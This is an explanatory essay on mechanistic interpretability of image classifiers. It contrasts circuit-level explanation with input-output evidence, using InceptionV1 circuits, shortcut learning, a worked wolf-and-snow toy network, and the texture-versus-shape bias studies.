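# Circuit-level explanation and input-output correlation as standards for understanding neural networks

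## Image classifiers and two ways of claiming to understand them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Someone who claims to understand one may mean that they know which images get which labels, and perhaps which changes to an image would change the label. They may also mean that they know which parts of the network produce the label, and how. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that began with image classifiers, uses this second, more demanding standard. The choice of standard matters in practice because a classifier can pass every test its makers set and still depend on something irrelevant, such as the grass under a cow.

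### From pixels to label scores

Inside a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 in all. A classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units that do a simple piece of arithmetic. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further fixed number (its bias), and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. That output is the unit's activation. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

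activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. Swapping the inputs gives 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, and because the unit replaces negative sums with zero, the activation is 0. An input with a positive weight pushes the activation up, one with a negative weight pushes it down, and the bias sets how large the weighted sum must be before the unit responds. Without the cut-off at zero, any stack of such layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

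Units in the first layer receive pixels, and those in later layers receive activations from the layer before. In most image classifiers of the kind discussed here, a unit receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and the network repeats the unit, with the same weights, at every position across the image. Engineers call this convolution. If one unit responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner, a copy responds to a vertical edge in the middle. Researchers usually count all the copies as one unit, and many call a unit a "neuron". The final layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

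ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, best known for a yearly competition in which classifiers had to choose among 1,000 labels. A team made up mostly of Google researchers won the 2014 competition with a network design called InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Most of the circuit research on image classifiers concerns this network. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes 22 layers with weights, and its layer-by-layer counts add up to about 6.8 million weights and biases. A single trained copy, given one view of each photograph, ranked the right label among its top five about 90% of the time. That accuracy is impressive because the labels are fine-grained, with separate ones for Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

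Engineers chose the number of layers, the number of units in each and the size of the patches, but a training procedure set the 6.8 million weights. The weights start close to random. A computer runs a few labelled images through the network, compares the scores with the correct labels, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller, and moves on to the next few images. InceptionV1 was trained this way on about 1.2 million photographs, without anyone specifying what a dog's ear looks like or that ears matter.

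Even the network's overall design was not fully understood. Szegedy and colleagues had a theoretical motive for it, but cautioned that this might have little to do with the network's success. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts newer AI systems that write text with ordinary software, which does what it does because a person programmed it to. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built", which also fits image classifiers.

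Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight and compute the scores for any photograph by hand. They would get the right scores without learning why the network produced them. In the 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares this to reading a computer program in which every definition is blank. Something that might be a line detector and something that might be a dog detector are each set equal to a row of question marks. A weight of 0.3 between two units means little until one knows what the two units respond to, so Olah works out the units first and then the weights between them.

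The field's two basic terms are "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as an edge, a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Often a single unit's activation tracks a feature, but sometimes it takes a combination of units. A circuit is a set of units and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the terms their present sense. It began by proposing that researchers treat individual units, and even individual weights, as worth serious study.

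### The barometer and the storm

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Someone who has watched the needle for years can forecast well without knowing anything about air pressure. Someone who understands air pressure knows why the needle and the weather usually move together, and that pushing the needle down won't bring rain. More importantly, they know when the forecast will fail, such as when someone carries the barometer up a mountain and the needle falls under a clear sky.

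The first standard for understanding a classifier rests on input-output evidence, which shows only which outputs go with which inputs. One example is a count of how many of 50,000 photographs the classifier labels correctly. Another is an experiment in which a researcher paints out the background of each photograph and records whether the label changes. This experiment goes well beyond passive observation, because the researcher intervenes and can learn whether the background affects the label. But it still provides only input-output evidence, because it doesn't show how the classifier got from the pixels to the label.

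The second standard is circuit-level explanation. To meet it, a person must name the internal parts that produce the behaviour, state what each part computes and how the parts connect, and give an account that others can test by changing those parts.

InceptionV1 recognises dogs whether they face left or right, as input-output tests on ordinary photographs will confirm, but a network could do this in at least two ways. It could ignore direction and respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, or it could detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combine the results. Olah and colleagues thought training might well produce the first mechanism, which is easier. When they traced the weights through four layers, they instead found two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, that suppress each other through negative weights, and later units that respond to either direction.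 Unlike the first mechanism, this one predicts that removing a unit from the right-facing pathway should make the network worse at recognising right-facing animals in particular. Olah reports that removing the right-facing unit for heads with necks did cause the network to misclassify animals facing right.

Evidence from inside a network can also be merely correlational, so looking inside does not by itself meet the second standard. Olah gives the example of a unit in InceptionV1 that has high activations for photographs of dog heads. The unit could be detecting dog heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads, since a detector for any of these would activate on the same photographs. To distinguish between them, Olah used feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an artificial image step by step to maximise the unit's activation. The resulting image combined snout, eyes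 and fur in roughly the layout of a head, which counts against the snout and fur explanations. Olah and colleagues complain that researchers on both sides of such disputes lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

### Where the name came from

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a short history of the term, traces its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The first article, *Zoom In*, uses the word "mechanistic" in its note on author contributions, which dates Olah's first attempts to explain neurons through their weights to 2018.

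Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from most interpretability research on image classifiers at the time, which produced heat maps. These mark the parts of an image that a method rates as important for the output, and many researchers had come to distrust them. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain, who had lost patience with heat maps, telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted to use the name to show people like that colleague that his work was different and deserved a second look. Researchers have since applied the name to work on language models and broadened its meaning considerably, and they still disagree about what it covers.

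### Right on every test image

One might reply that if a classifier gets the labels right, its users have no reason beyond curiosity to care how.

The usual way to check a classifier is to shuffle labelled images, train on one part and test on the rest. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training images, but misses one that relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the classifier. Shuffling spreads the shortcut evenly over both parts, so a network that depends on it scores as well on the test images as one that does not.

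Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data. The network could classify by shape, as people do, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. It did very well on new images with the same layout, as it would have under any of the three rules. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than guessing, which showed that it had relied on position.

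Photographs also contain shortcuts of this sort that nobody planted. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will be right about most cows. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that failed on a cow at the beach, and a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They argue that larger collections of photographs do not solve the problem, because cows mostly stand on grass in those too.

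Input-output evidence is still useful. Moving the stars was an input-output test, and it exposed the shortcut at once. But the experimenters knew what to vary because they had arranged the positions themselves. In general, somebody has to think of the right alternative explanation before they can test it. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story they heard from a colleague about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost their apparent ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Until someone thought of smell, every successful run looked like further evidence that the rats could see the colours.

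Knowing how a network is built can sometimes make the lucky guess unnecessary. The network that sorted stars from moons had separate weights for every position in the image. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the same shortcut. As described above, a convolutional network repeats the same weights across the image, so a unit's output does not indicate its position. Someone who knows this can rule out the position rule before testing any images.

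But that example makes the second standard look better than it is, because the relevant fact is part of the design, which engineers choose and can look up. Whether a trained network relies on cows or on grass depends on its weights, which are slow to interpret. After a systematic study of InceptionV1, Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He added that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

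If experiments on inputs reveal causes, and units inside a network can mislead by correlation, what separates the two standards? What has each delivered on image classifiers, where researchers have tried both? And if circuit-level understanding is the better safeguard against shortcuts, could the law require it? Amodei wants far more of this research, but he opposed a mandate when he wrote his essay, partly because he thought it unclear what such a law should require companies to do.

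## What makes an explanation mechanistic

A law requiring mechanistic understanding would first have to define "mechanistic", and researchers who use the word disagree about what it means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses, two technical ones that concern what the research does and two cultural ones that mostly concern who does it.

### Four uses of one word

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain all or part of how it turns inputs into outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe use "causal mechanism" to mean a function that turns causes into effects in a lawlike way. In an image classifier, this could be a weighted sum of the activations of units for snouts, eyes and fur that determines the activation of a unit for dog heads.

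This use of "mechanistic" excludes input-output evidence. It also excludes research that looks inside the network without establishing causes, such as a finding that a unit activates strongly for photographs of dogs.

In the broad technical use, any description of a network's weights or activations counts as mechanistic, including the finding about the dog photographs. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that the meaning was bound to widen, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. They also observe that current work labeled mechanistic rarely mentions causality.

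Published definitions differ in how strict they are. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. This definition states a goal but doesn't specify what evidence a translation needs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a mechanistic explanation describes internal variables and causal pathways, predicts what happens on new examples, and can be tested by intervening. The explanation must also locate the computation in particular parts of the network and show how smaller pieces combine to produce the behaviour.

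"Mechanistic" has two cultural uses, which have little to do with method and don't help in deciding whether an explanation is right. The narrow use refers to research from the community that grew up around Olah's circuits work and the AI safety movement. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to that community if its lead authors entered the field that way. Two teams could therefore run the same experiment on the same classifier, and only one would have done mechanistic interpretability. The broad use covers all interpretability research, including the heat maps that Olah wanted to set his work apart from.

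### Four conditions

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out four conditions that come close to the narrow technical use. An explanation qualifies if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The paper illustrates these conditions mostly with everyday things such as pens and metal rods, but counterparts for image classifiers are easy to find.

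A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the software around it. Szegedy and colleagues won the 2014 competition by averaging the scores of seven networks over 144 crops of each photograph. Suppose their entry recognised a distant dog because one of the crops showed it close up. That is a good explanation of the entry's success, but it isn't model-level, because the cropping happens outside the network. An explanation of why one of the networks gave one crop a high score for "beagle", in terms of that network's units for ears and snouts, is model-level.

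An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. An explanation that cites a particular unit and its activation is ontic, since anyone with the network's file can look the activation up. If an explanation says that busy backgrounds use up a limited supply of attention, it isn't ontic unless someone can find that supply among the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation puts the causes in a sensible order, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

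Everybody agrees that the unit and its activation exist, but whether the unit represents, say, pointed ears is harder to decide. For this question, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation. First, the activation must correlate with pointed ears. Second, the network must use the activation, so that removing the information makes the network worse at its task. Third, the activation must be able to misrepresent the input. If a researcher copies it from a photograph of a wolf into the network's processing of a photograph of a seal, the network should become more likely to treat the seal as an animal with pointed ears. A researcher can check the correlation by watching the network run, but the other two tests require intervention.

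A causal-mechanistic explanation describes every step from cause to effect. Olah and colleagues' account of the mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads meets this standard for the layers it covers. Other statements about the same units could be true without explaining how activations in one layer produce activations in the next. "Photographs that strongly activate this unit nearly always get a dog label" reports a statistical association. "The network has this unit because detecting heads reduces its errors" gives a purpose, and "networks of this kind always learn edge detectors first" states a general law.

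*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as falsifiable if it yields testable predictions. The account of the mirrored pathways meets this standard because Olah's removal of a right-facing unit could have contradicted it. "The network recognises dogs by combining many subtle cues" does not, because it's hard to imagine an experiment that would count against it.

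A mechanistic explanation can still be false. Suppose an explanation attributes a network's behaviour to a particular pathway. If removing that pathway made no difference to the behaviour, the explanation would be just as falsifiable, but probably wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a measure of accuracy called explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the activations that an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's own. Behavioural faithfulness, by contrast, requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs.

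Saphra and Wiegreffe report a stricter proposal, which would reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from the network's input to its output. It comes from work on causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a complicated one. The account of the dog heads would not qualify, because it starts from units in the middle of the network that it doesn't explain and stops before the label scores. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the proposal would exclude most early work in the field and hasn't yet been widely adopted.

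A complete path is also easy to supply if nobody has to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has at least one complete explanation, a record of all the arithmetic that turns a given input into its output. They call this the straightforward explanation. It even amounts to a proof that the network gives that output, but it is no more enlightening than Olah's program in which every definition is blank. A useful explanation has to compress the arithmetic, which means leaving things out. How much it can leave out depends on its purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to monitor or steer it.

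### Parts, activities and interventions

Philosophers of science developed the idea of mechanistic explanation with biology in mind. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to finishing conditions. Entities are parts, with properties such as location and structure, and activities are what the parts do to cause change. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include release, diffusion and binding.

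Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies the scheme to image classifiers. The entities include neurons, filters and layers. The activities include convolution, the cut-off at zero, and pooling, which merges the outputs of neighbouring units. The process begins when an image enters the network and ends when the network converts its final scores into probabilities. This description is correct but applies to every convolutional network of the same design, including one with random weights, so it doesn't explain why a particular network classifies a husky as a wolf. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, instead look for mechanisms in the structure that emerges during training, and set aside the design that engineers specified beforehand.

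Craver's later work distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which describe parts and activities that could produce a behaviour, from how-actually explanations, which describe the ones that do. Someone who has watched a vending machine tell coins apart could guess that it sorts them by weight, size or magnetism. Each guess is a how-possibly explanation until somebody opens the machine and checks how it works. The suggestion that InceptionV1 recognises dogs from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout was also a reasonable how-possibly explanation.

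Looking inside a system isn't always enough to explain it, because a part can be close to the relevant process and contribute nothing to it. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a test. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must not coincide with another cause of Y. Pushing down the barometer's needle meets both conditions.

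Interventions on image classifiers often change more than the researcher intends. Painting flat grey over the snow behind a wolf removes the snow but also adds a grey patch with a sharp outline, and either change might alter the score. The same problem arises inside the network when a researcher sets an activation to zero that normally stays well above zero. The rest of the network then receives a combination of activations that no photograph would produce.

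*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers who try to reverse-engineer a network commit themselves to causal claims, whether or not they state them. Their evidence may not support those claims. For example, "This unit makes the network say 'dog'" is a claim about what would happen if the unit's activation were different, but a list of photographs that activate the unit only shows which inputs it responds to.

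### Two distinctions and four kinds of evidence

Woodward's test applies to inputs as well as internal units. This is easy to miss because writers often conflate two distinctions: one between observing a network and intervening on it, and one between evidence from inputs and outputs alone and evidence from inside the network. Rabiza, for instance, reports a growing consensus that the field should move beyond correlation and input-output analysis towards causal reasoning and intervention. That wording groups experiments on inputs with mere correlation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do separate observation from intervention, but they do not distinguish interventions on the network from interventions on its inputs.

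Keeping both distinctions gives four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation of inputs and outputs | Counting correct labels on ordinary photographs | How accurate the classifier is on photographs like these | Which property of the photographs it relies on |
| Intervention on inputs | Painting out the background and recording the label | Whether the background affects the label | How the network gets from the pixels to the label |
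| Observation of internals | Recording which photographs activate a unit | What the unit's activation goes along with | Whether the unit affects the label |
| Intervention on internals | Removing the unit and recording the label | Whether the unit affects the label on these photographs | Whether it matters on other photographs |

Reading the weights is an unusual kind of observation because weights determine what a unit does with any input. In a small enough network, a reader can work out the result of every experiment without running one. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can follow all the consequences, so researchers need interventions to check their interpretations.

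### Wolves, snow and three small networks

The differences are easiest to see in a network that one can work through by hand. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture contains snow and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be 1 if it contains a wolf's face and 0 if it doesn't. Three networks take these two numbers and output 1 for "wolf" or 0 for "no wolf". Network A outputs x₂. Network B outputs x₁, so it is really a snow detector. Network C has two internal units, h₁ and h₂, and adds them up:

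h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

The unit h₁ responds only to a wolf on snow, because snow or a wolf alone gives 1 − 1 = 0. The unit h₂ responds only to a wolf without snow, because its negative weight on snow cancels the wolf's contribution when both are present. The two inputs can each be 0 or 1, so there are four possible pictures.

| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Output of A | Output of B | h₁ | h₂ | Output of C |
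|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow, no wolf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf, no snow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf on snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose snow and wolves always appear together in the collected photographs. Then only the empty field and the wolf on snow occur, and all three networks get both right. More photographs of the same kind would not help tell the networks apart.

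Changing the inputs can expose B's shortcut without anyone looking inside it. If someone paints out the snow behind a wolf, A and C still output 1, while B drops to 0. If someone keeps the snow and removes the wolf, A and C output 0, while B still outputs 1. But A and C agree on all four possible pictures, so changing the inputs can't distinguish them.

Someone with only this evidence might well describe C as a network that passes on x₂. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, that description is behaviourally faithful to C but not explanatorily faithful, and in Craver's terms it is a how-possibly explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that scientists fall back on simplicity when several hypotheses fit the data, and that such criteria don't always single out one explanation. In this case simplicity would single out the incorrect description, making the mistake more likely.

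Philosophers have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this argument to neural networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation bore no relation to what the network does. The argument depends on predicting every layer, because the description of A correctly predicts C's outputs too.

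One has to look inside to tell A from C, and even there observation can mislead. Only h₂ responds to wolves on bare ground. But in the photographs where snow and wolves coincide, h₁ is active for every wolf and h₂ is never active, so a researcher who relied on these activations would mistake h₁ for the wolf detector and h₂ for a dead unit.

Interventions can correct this if researchers choose the right pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two usual tests. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the component, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Removing h₂ from network C changes nothing on snowy pictures, with or without a wolf. Researchers who tested only snowy pictures would conclude that h₂ was unnecessary. If they then deleted it to save computation, the network would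 miss every wolf on bare ground.

To test for sufficiency, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another. On an empty field, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If the researcher sets h₂ to 1, its value for a wolf on bare ground, the output rises to 1. Copying h₁ from the picture of a wolf on snow has the same effect. Either unit is therefore sufficient for the output "wolf", but which one is necessary depends on the picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and to a distribution of examples.

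The distinction between networks A and C matters because their outputs match whenever both inputs are 0 or 1 but can differ for values in between. Suppose that a half-hidden wolf's face gives x₂ = 0.5 and patchy snow gives x₁ = 0.5. Network A outputs 0.5. In network C, h₁ = max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0 and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the output is 0 and C fails to detect the wolf. In deep snow or on bare ground, C gives the same half-hidden face a score of 0.5, just as A does.

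Testing C on different inputs would also reveal this flaw, but only if somebody thought to include patchy snow. Someone who had examined C's two units could predict the flaw before taking any photographs. This is the main practical argument for looking inside a network, though it is much stronger for a network with two internal units than for one with 10,000.

### Whether understanding needs mechanism

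Some philosophers doubt that understanding depends on mechanistic explanation. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence linking a neural network to the part of the world it is about limits what people can learn from it more than its inner complexity does. One of her examples is a classifier that diagnoses melanoma from photographs of skin. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous. According to Sullivan, this evidence allows the classifier to contribute to understanding the disease, even if nobody knows how its layers carry out the computation.

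Sullivan's argument depends on the classifier responding to the mole. If doctors tended to lay a ruler beside the moles that worried them, a network could do well by detecting rulers, and what dermatologists know about moles would be irrelevant. Someone could check for this by covering the ruler. That is an intervention on the input, and it requires no knowledge of circuits. Her position is therefore stronger than it may look to someone who equates input-output evidence with correlation.

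Kästner and Crook hold that some purposes do require knowledge of the mechanism. They are arguing against what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, not against Sullivan. In this strategy, researchers develop separate methods for separate questions. For example, one method estimates which parts of an input mattered for a single decision, and another finds changes to the input that would have led to a different decision. Kästner and Crook agree that such methods are useful for the questions they address, but deny that they allow anyone to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions, which is what safety depends on. Testing can't provide those predictions either, because there are far too many possible inputs. They conclude that researchers need to understand the functional organisation of the whole system, meaning its relevant parts and how they work together to produce its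 behaviour.

Kästner and Crook's best example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images from the internet with the text that went with them. Researchers fooled it by sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple, which CLIP then classified as a phone. A heat map could mark the label as important for the output, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined the network's interior found units that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Kästner and Crook add that nobody could have foreseen it from ordinary reliability testing. They may be right, but sticking a label on an apple is itself an easy input-output test, and it demonstrated the failure without any knowledge of the units. The units explain the failure and suggest where to look for others like it.

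Kästner and Crook also have no example of a whole system that anyone understands. Their main case study is the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, which involves about 50,000 of the network's 6.8 million weights. They present it as a proof of principle. They concede that an explanation can be useful without covering individual weights, that the research takes a great deal of time and money, and that it may be worth doing only where the stakes are high.

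Sullivan disagrees with Kästner and Crook less than it seems, because they want to understand different things. Sullivan wants to know what a scientist can learn about skin cancer by using a network, while Kästner and Crook want to know what the network itself will do next. The second question is the one that matters to someone who has to approve a classifier for use, but that doesn't mean answering it requires knowing the mechanism.

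*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) defends a less demanding approach to the same question. It aims to predict how a model will respond to unseen inputs, not how it will respond when researchers alter its parts. It looks for correlations between internal patterns and behaviour across many trained models, and notes that other sciences often rely on correlation too. On this approach, an internal pattern can help predict behaviour even if removing it would change nothing, though the correlation may not hold in new conditions.

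Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a different kind of understanding, a mathematical theory of training that predicts average behaviour and coarse statistics without trying to describe everything in a network. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other. Such a theory might one day predict how often training on snowy photographs of wolves produces a snow detector, but the buyer of a particular network would still have to examine it to find out whether it was a snow detector.

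## Texture or shape: learning about a classifier by changing its images

Researchers can also study a particular network without examining its internals. The best-known experiment of this kind used only images and labels, and it changed what many researchers believed about image classifiers. Some results did not fit the usual account, in which a convolutional network assembles edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Networks could still label images with the object's overall shape scrambled, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture.

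In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images by shape or by texture. They began by removing texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings. But these networks had trained only on photographs, so they might fail on a silhouette simply because it was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made images that look more or less natural but whose shape and texture support different answers.

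### A cat with an elephant's skin

The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no such texture, so they used a picture filled with bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks under test labelled correctly.

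The experimenters then merged the pictures in pairs using style transfer. This technique adjusts an image step by step until the activations it produces in a neural network resemble those for the cat picture in their layout and those for the elephant skin in their overall statistics, regardless of position. The result is a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. The experimenters made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They excluded 80 from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle filled with bicycles.

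Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, the experimenters mapped the 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat". A trial counted towards the result only if the answer matched the image's shape or texture, so a trial where someone answered "truck" for the cat with elephant skin would be excluded.

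shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 180 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 420, and something else for 600. Its shape bias is 180/600, or 30%, and the 600 other answers don't affect it.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, had 22.1%, and VGG-16 had 17.2%. The older AlexNet came closest to people, with 42.9%. InceptionV1 had 31.2%. People also found it hard to do otherwise. When the experimenters told another group to ignore the shapes and report the textures, their shape bias fell only to about 70%, according to Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

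This is causal evidence by Woodward's standard, even though the experimenters didn't record activations or read weights. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with cat fur, so accuracy on those photographs can't show which of the two mattered. Here the experimenters chose which texture went with which shape and used every pairing equally often. If the labels follow the texture across the pairings, something about the texture pictures is making the difference, though it proved harder to determine exactly what.

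### Retraining on paintings

If texture is enough to sort ImageNet's photographs, training is unlikely to produce anything more elaborate. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by changing the training images as well. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur, for example, kept its outline but took on the painting's brushwork, so texture no longer predicted the label.

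The standard ResNet-50 ranked the right label among its top five for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of the restyled ones. A copy trained on restyled images did so for 79.0% of those and 82.6% of ordinary photographs, even though it had started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the standard network. Both networks had the same design, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

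To check the restyling, the experimenters used BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that looks at small patches and cannot relate distant ones. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, BagNet reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 10.0% on restyled ones. The first figure shows that tiny patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet.

The paper's subtitle also claims that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but this claim is less well supported. Training on both kinds of image, then on ordinary ones alone, raised accuracy on photographs from 76.1% to 76.7%. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, training on both kinds together cut the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network with the 81% shape bias, which was trained on restyled images alone, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*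 (2024) compared networks trained in many ways and found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs falls steadily as shape bias rises.

### Removing one cue at a time

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake questioned the texture finding itself in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022). They changed the images and the procedure to resemble the way psychologists test children, and the networks preferred shape across three experiments. In a control experiment described in an appendix to their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues had already found that the networks' texture bias was less pronounced when silhouettes were filled with texture and the background was left white.

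Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that style transfer carries over colour and bits of local shape along with the texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, so the texture category fills more of the image than the shape category does. The icons people clicked on were also silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

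They also argue that an experiment with conflicting cues measures the wrong thing, because it shows which cue wins a conflict rather than how much a network relies on each cue in ordinary photographs. For example, an imaginary network gives a label 3 points if the image has the matching texture and 2 points if it has the matching shape, then picks the label with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so this network has a shape bias of 0%. But if the fur is smoothed away in an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other label gets none, so the network loses no accuracy.

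Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time. They collected 50 photographs for each of the same 16 categories, mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled with great confidence. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The figures give accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

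| | 3 × 3 shuffle (global shape) | 6 × 6 shuffle (local shape) | Smoothing (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. They also found that the result varies with the subject of the images, since the same design trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost a lot of accuracy when they smoothed the texture.

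The 80% and 28% figures are not directly comparable because the two alterations were not equally strong. By the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap may reflect how much of each cue was missing. The paper acknowledges that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds a pattern of blocks that could itself cause a network to make errors.

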